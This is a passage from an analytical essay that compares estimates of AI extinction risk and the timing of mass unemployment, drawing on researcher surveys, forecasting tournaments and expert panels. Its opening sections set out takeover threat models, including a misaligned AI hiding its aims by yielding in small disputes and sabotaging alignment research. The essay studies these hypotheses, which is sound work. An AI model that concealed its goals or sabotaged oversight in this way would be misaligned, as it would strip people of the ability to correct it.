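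Davidson also tries to write the most convincing version of the story he doubts. In it, about 20 leading AI companies, in several rival parts of the world, compete for customers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies sell more of it. The AI spends some resources on pointless projects of its own, and people come to believe this is fine. The few who object use AI less, found fewer companies and own less of the economy each year. This explains how people might give up control without anyone seizing it, but the people in the story are still alive, with a shrinking share of a growing economy.

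One of the paper's authors, replying to comments on LessWrong, suggested another ending, in which gradual disempowerment makes an AI takeover more likely. This argument is stronger than one that relies on neglect or pollution. If AI already ran the factories, the army and the courts, a misaligned system would have little left to take, and there might already be enough robots to keep it running without people. Most people would have lost their jobs by then. But the deaths would still result from a misaligned AI deciding to kill people, or not caring whether they lived, so this ending depends on the same uncertain premises about misalignment as a sudden takeover.

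### Three possible worlds

The danger of losing every job depends on what the AI that takes them wants.

| | Aligned AI, no jobs | Misaligned AI, no jobs | Sudden takeover, jobs intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the work | AI | AI | People, until the takeover |
| What people live on | Property and transfers | Whatever AI leaves them | Wages, until the takeover |
| Who can change course | The people who control the AI | Eventually no one | No one, once AI has won |
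| Risk of extinction | Low | High | High |

"Aligned" in the first column means only that the AI does what its controllers want. People might live like comfortable pensioners from birth if voters control it, but if a few company heads or officials do, everyone else depends on their generosity. The risk of extinction is low because the people in control want to live, although they could still start a war or make a disastrous mistake. Duvenaud would put the risk higher, since he thinks competition could lead to outcomes nobody wants even if AI is aligned.

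The first two worlds might look identical in employment statistics for years. People would notice the difference only when they tried to change something important, such as the tax on AI companies or the system that ran the courts. Even then, a misaligned AI might hide the difference by giving way in small disputes until it no longer had to.

A world between the first two, in which AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power, might not last. Davidson expects people to use millions of superintelligent systems for alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If those systems were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would again be an AI that seeks power.

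In the third scenario, AI becomes able to defeat people before it has taken their jobs. Neither a basic income nor laws reserving jobs for humans would help, because people would lose control while they still had work and money.

The order of events is least clear in the second world. The last death would come after mass unemployment, but the point of no return could come before or after it. People might lose control of the army and the courts while most of them still worked as carers, cooks and builders, or they might keep control of both for decades after the last factory laid off its workers.

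## What surveys of AI researchers found

The best-known estimates of the extinction risk come from surveys of AI researchers, which date back to at least 1972. That year, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked, among other things, about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, about half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

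Most of the figures people quote today come from a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, which Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results and was published in a journal in 2025. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

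AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* asked for newer figures, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. The 2023 answers therefore seem to be the latest available from this series, although AI has changed a great deal since then.

### How AI Impacts ran the survey

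The organisers tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92%. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of those people took part. The organisers offered each person $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for about 16 minutes' work.

Most questions went to a random fraction of the respondents so that the survey could cover many topics in that time. But nearly everyone answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For one, respondents had to assume that AI will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

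The other question came in three versions, and each respondent saw only one. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, give the results for each:

- The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
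- The loss-of-control version gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median of 661 answers was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.
- The hundred-year version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added. The median of 655 answers was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

For the general version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% for the loss-of-control version and 41% for the hundred-year version. When the same people divided 100% among five effects, 38% gave at least 10% to the extremely bad one. The median for that effect was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, possibly because respondents had to share out a fixed total.

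These answers are not fully consistent. Respondents gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from losing control of AI than to one from AI advances of any kind, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered the two versions, but with groups this large, the probability of such a gap between the means arising by chance is below 1%. Naming a specific danger may have made it seem more likely. The gap between the medians matters less, because people answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change.

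The mean answer to the hundred-year version is almost nine-tenths of the mean for the general version, which has no deadline. This suggests that respondents expect any such catastrophe fairly soon by historical standards.

Each of these figures combines the probability of human extinction with that of permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to each. A researcher who answered 5% might put extinction at 4%, or at 0.5%. AI Impacts sees some evidence that extinction's share is low, because some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about such outcomes.

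### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 80%, divided by five, or 16%. If the most worried researcher raises their answer to 95%, the mean rises to 23% but the median stays at 5%.

The real answers are distributed similarly, with most researchers giving low probabilities and a minority giving much higher ones. On the question about five effects, one in ten researchers gave the extremely bad effect a probability of at least 25%.

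Medians can also mislead when someone reads several together. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists means of 23% for an extremely good effect, 29% for good on balance, 21% for neutral, 18% for bad on balance and 9% for extremely bad, which add up to 100%. The medians, in the same order, are 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%, even though each respondent's answers had to total 100%.

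The median better describes a typical researcher, and a few careless answers can't change it much. But someone who needs a single probability to act on has a reason to use the mean if they have no idea which researchers have the best judgement. If each of the five researchers above is equally likely to have the right figure, the overall probability is one-fifth of 1%, plus one-fifth of 2%, and so on, which comes to 16%. Reports that researchers put the risk at 5% and reports that they put it at 16% may therefore be based on the same answers.

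Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so neither figure means that most are pessimists. But almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and most of the pessimists gave at least that chance to extremely good ones.

### Earlier surveys

AI Impacts also asked the question about five effects in 2016 and 2022, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% each time. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean hardly changed, at 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and researchers brought forward many of their forecasts of AI's abilities, but they did not become more worried overall.

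Other surveys suggest that the answer depends a good deal on which researchers take part. Müller and Bostrom put a similar question to four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of 549 invitees replied. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, three times the 8% among the most-cited authors in AI. It was 18% among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 6% among members of a Greek professional association. Only 29 of the most-cited authors and 26 of the Greek researchers replied, so the figures for those two groups are rough.

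Grace and colleagues also mention a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, in which the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive, and respondents could consider it plausible but very unlikely.

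### Who answered and who did not

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts reached took part in its survey, and they might have been unusually worried about AI. The organisers reply that this response rate is normal for such a large survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but its results would predict about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. The survey was well run by the usual standards, but its sample could still be biased.

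AI Impacts also points out that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. However, it included the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, from which some people could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% continued to the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

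The organisers also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. The estimates might therefore have been higher if more researchers from Asia had responded.

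People who campaign or do research on AI risk were probably more eager to take part, but AI Impacts doubts that many did. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This is AI Impacts' best evidence, since people who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it.

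The median for everyone invited remains somewhat uncertain because about 85% of them did not take part. On the question about five effects, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. For the median among everyone invited to be at least 5%, about 49% of those who did not take part would have to do the same (0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%). If only 40% of them did, that median would be below 5%.

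The claim that many AI researchers see a real risk is much safer. Even if only a quarter of the researchers who didn't respond would have put the risk at 5% or more, about 30% of all those contacted would hold that view.

Critics have also pointed out that the survey was paid for by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. It also says it spent much of the money on paying respondents to reduce bias. It accepts that some bias may remain, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether those who had not been responding think differently.

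### Two dates for machines that can do all human work

The same survey contains two forecasts of when AI could replace human labour, and their dates for a 50% chance are 69 years apart. The first is for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Combining 1,714 answers gives a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The second is for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Combining 774 answers gives a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The organisers told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore how quickly employers would adopt it.

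If the gap is real, it supports the argument that extinction could come first. AI that was better than people at every task would presumably have the abilities needed for a takeover. If such AI arrived in 2047 but machines couldn't do some jobs until 2116, there would be decades in which AI might be able to take over while some people still had those jobs. If both dates describe the same event, there would be no such period, and the order would depend on the lags in Kokotajlo's argument.

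Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Other answers in the survey are just as hard to reconcile. Respondents expected that machines would not be able to fully replace surgeons or AI researchers until after 2047, although those jobs also consist of tasks. They also gave a median chance of 60% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Counting from 2047, that would be by 2077, which is 39 years before the date by which they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every job. Different random groups answered these questions, but they all came from the same pool of researchers.

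Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider four particular occupations and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlooked when reading the phrase "every task". They may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Some may have given the date when employers would *use* the machines, despite the instructions. The instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific progress also appeared only in the question about tasks.

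When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, 91 answers were in computing and mathematics, the largest group, and 77 were in the sciences. If many people find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own job, that could explain part of the delay and would make 2116 a poor forecast.

The combined forecast also depends on how the answers are merged. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the organisers must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Grace and colleagues average the curves, so people who expect something never to happen can make the combined date much later. If one respondent in five answered "never", the other four respondents' probabilities would have to average 62.5% before the combined probability reached 50%.

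Both dates are probably too late. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 respondents also gave AI even odds of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years after the survey.

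Neither date is a forecast of mass unemployment, which could arrive before machines can do every occupation, or long afterwards if employers are slow to use them. Nobody asked these researchers whether extinction or mass unemployment would come first.

The survey's organisers asked researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked above near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless, but false information and the manipulation of public opinion ranked above both. These ratings don't separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be.

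### Other groups

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. They also expected AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy to arrive much sooner. The median year by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving was 2033.

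Even in this group the answers ranged from 5% to 95%, partly because respondents defined disempowerment differently. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still had a major influence on it.

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of AI safety, so a high average estimate is unsurprising. One critic also complained that the summit had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had given them essays supporting those views. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. That addresses the bias from the essays, but not the larger bias from who attended.

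Another recent survey is easy to misread as much more alarming than it is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The mean estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

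But a "catastrophe" in that study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, far short of extinction. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and some had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts.

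This study is unusual in covering job losses and dangerous AI on the same scale. Assuming practical and affordable precautions, the experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 9% for misaligned AI and 12% for dangerous capabilities. These figures are little help in judging whether extinction or mass unemployment would come first, because a rise in unemployment that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, and so might a cyberattack that cost as much.

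The highest estimates came from the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where the speaker was Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents were asked AI Impacts' general question, but were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from ranges instead of giving exact figures. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

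This audience was unusual, even for Harvard. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were surveyed on the same statement in 2024.

Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates during the evening and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. These groups are very small, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the results suggest that an hour of persuasion can change a newcomer's estimate by more than 5 percentage points, when a typical AI researcher's entire estimate is 5%.

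### The answers of language models

Answers from AI systems are more uniform. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. The table compares these results with those of the human groups.

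| Group | Date | Size | Event | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of AI experts | 2012–13 | 170 | Existential catastrophe, assuming human-level AI | None | Not given | 18% |
| AI researchers, general version | Oct 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, loss-of-control version | Oct 2023 | 661 | The same, because humans can't control AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
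| AI researchers, hundred-year version | Oct 2023 | 655 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, five effects | Oct 2023 | 2,704 | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming AI better at every task | None | 5% | 9% |
| Delphi experts | Sept–Nov 2025 | 272 in all, fewer per risk | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Not given | 21.5% |
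| AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | March 2026 | 89 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies are unimpeded | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience, after the event | March 2026 | 89 | The same | None | 60–80% | 56.9% |
| Language models | Nov 2026 | 241 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10.0% | 10.2% |

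The models' median and mean are almost equal because very few models gave an extreme answer. The middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers' answers to the same question. In 88% of their answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. The other options included malicious use, competition between developers and failures within organisations.

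Kauk doubts that the models' agreement is as meaningful as agreement among 241 human experts who had each studied the question separately. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes published surveys of AI researchers, and then adjust how the models answer. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the 10% figure is plausibly an average of what people have written, and warns that chatbots may give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

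Two of the results are harder to explain as simple averaging. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate but a higher upper limit on the risk. Kauk considers whether newer models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities, but the data don't show this, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. One test would be to train a model without any of the published estimates and see whether its estimate was still about 10%.

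## What forecasting tournaments and panels found

Participants in forecasting tournaments spend weeks or months on their answers, explain them in writing, argue with people who disagree and can win money for accuracy. By comparison, the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey spent about 16 minutes on it and stood to gain nothing from being right. Many tournament participants are superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Tournament estimates are mostly lower than those in the surveys, partly because the organisers ask about narrower events.

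### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. About 30 AI experts answered the main questions about AI.

The tournament had four stages. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and submitted new forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October, after the final stage.

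The organisers asked about AI extinction, including a fall in the population below 5,000, and about AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dead within five years). The median answers were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
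| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports the tournament's median estimates of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. People often quote these figures as if they were about AI alone. The matching figures for a catastrophe from any cause are 9% and 20%.

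Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%, though dividing one median by another shows only roughly what a typical person believed. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their estimate for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of killing everyone, about a fifth of their estimate for AI.

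In their written explanations, the sceptics argued that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that it might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Those who were more worried replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, or that several AI systems might fight over resources and kill people in the process.

The organisers hoped that these arguments would bring the two groups together. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, explains that they expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction to combine to produce good answers. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm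 what they already thought, especially when their forecasts were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

The format may be partly responsible. One participant who commented on the announcement recalled slow replies, hasty notes and a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

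About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers. Some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore reflect who signed up and stayed, rather than what people learn by studying AI.

In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of the extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected tournament participants to be less sensitive to the wording, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much less sensitive they are.

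### Supposing that AGI arrives

Part of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would exist this century. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly.

On this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because some participants skipped the later survey. The comparison is slightly unfair because the later question did not specify a cause of extinction, so the 1% and 6% could include some risk from other dangers.

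Even when both groups assumed AGI would be built, the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters', so most of their disagreement must have been about what such AI would do rather than when it would arrive. With AGI, employers could also replace nearly everyone. The median forecaster in each group thought humanity had at least a 94% chance of surviving to 2100 in that world.

The superforecasters still prioritised AI despite their low estimates. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

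### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

Organisers normally score forecasts against what happened. A common method is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event the probability *p* receives a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true probability is *q* therefore expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to report an honest belief.

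Nobody would be alive after human extinction to be penalized for failing to predict it. A selfish forecaster can therefore ignore the first half of the formula and minimize (1 − *q*)*p*², which means answering 0% even if they privately put the risk at 30%. A forecaster who didn't think this way would still have to wait until 2100 for a score.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2100 is worthless to its owner. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives would not pay until 2100. At 4% interest, a little over five cents saved today would grow to $1 by then, so even someone certain of survival should pay no more than that for the contract, unless the market paid interest. A price of five cents would therefore not show that traders expected extinction.

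On Metaculus, people submit probabilities instead of trading contracts, which removes the problem with interest. But a user who forecasts a 0% chance of extinction will look accurate unless it happens, and then no one will be left to check. In 2023 the site's forecast was 1.9% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 3.99% for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 10%. Both figures lie between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts, but they predate most of the progress in AI described in earlier sections.

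For questions like these, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams and ask each to predict the other's median forecast. They can score these predictions within days. If the other team is trying hard to find the right answer, a team's best guide to that median is its own best estimate of the truth, so thinking carefully about the question should improve its score.

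Two teams could also score perfectly without any thought if everyone knows that published estimates of AI risk cluster around 5%, since both can simply answer 5%. Karger and colleagues propose ground rules to discourage lazy guessing and collusion, and they describe the method as a "silver standard", an imperfect substitute for checking forecasts against events. Under any set of rules, two teams that make the same mistake are still rewarded for it.

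In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts for dates after 2030 and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score, so participants could state an unusual view without losing points, but gained none for being honest.

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, which measures this skill, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar thinks this could justify giving more weight to the low estimates if people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the distant future. There is some evidence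 that they are more accurate on short-run questions.

However, the two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They could know each other's opinions very well without those opinions being right. In addition, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

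### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, the panel whose experts expect slightly more white-collar jobs by 2030. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how their views change. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The organisers asked about AI catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

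The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same experts' forecasts without either assumption, alongside forecasts from four leading AI models. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
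| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

None of these is an estimate of extinction risk. If about a fifth of AI catastrophes ended in extinction, which is roughly what the 2022 medians suggest, a 10% chance of catastrophe would mean a 2% chance of extinction. But the panel might not accept that proportion.

The experts' 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, although AI has improved much faster than most people expected. The estimate could have fallen without anyone becoming less worried, because LEAP recruited a different group of experts, and the 2022 group was small and had close ties to effective altruism.

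LEAP's forecasters mostly agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. An AI catastrophe would have to kill 16 million times as many people as an event with 50 deaths, so these forecasts are compatible with a low estimate of the larger risk.

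It is unclear whether a smaller disaster would lead to protective laws. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that governments may be readier to act than some forecasters assumed.

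LEAP's organisers asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. *Introducing LEAP* presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, but a reader objected that this misdescribed the question. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

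The four AI models' median forecast was higher than the experts' median for every date, but the models' forecasts differed. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The forecasts may also echo published human estimates, as Kauk warned about other models.

### When the panel expects AGI

The organisers had asked about AGI a few weeks earlier, in the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a demanding definition of AGI. The AI must be on sale and may cost up to five times as much as a person. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

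The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives this century, gives a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

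The cost limit matters to the order of events because AI could meet the panel's definition while still being too expensive to cause mass unemployment. No employer would replace a $50,000-a-year accountant with AI that costs $250,000 a year to do the same work. But as Kokotajlo pointed out, someone might pay that much for AI that could help them gain power.

The survey also showed that forecasters' expectations had risen. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the organisers asked panellists to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7 on the scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

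Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. The scale measures how much AI will change society, not whether the change will be good. Most people in both groups expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the US over the next 20 years.

### How the forecasts have held up

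The superforecasters had reason to revise their views. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these were about AI's performance on difficult tests, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

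| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. The gap wasn't due to superforecasters underestimating technology in general, since both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

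Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to trust the group medians above more than any one person's estimate.

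More recent forecasts have made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. The forecasters who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own published forecasts were also too slow.

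AI came close to one of the forecasts in LEAP's eighth survey before the survey closed. Panellists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

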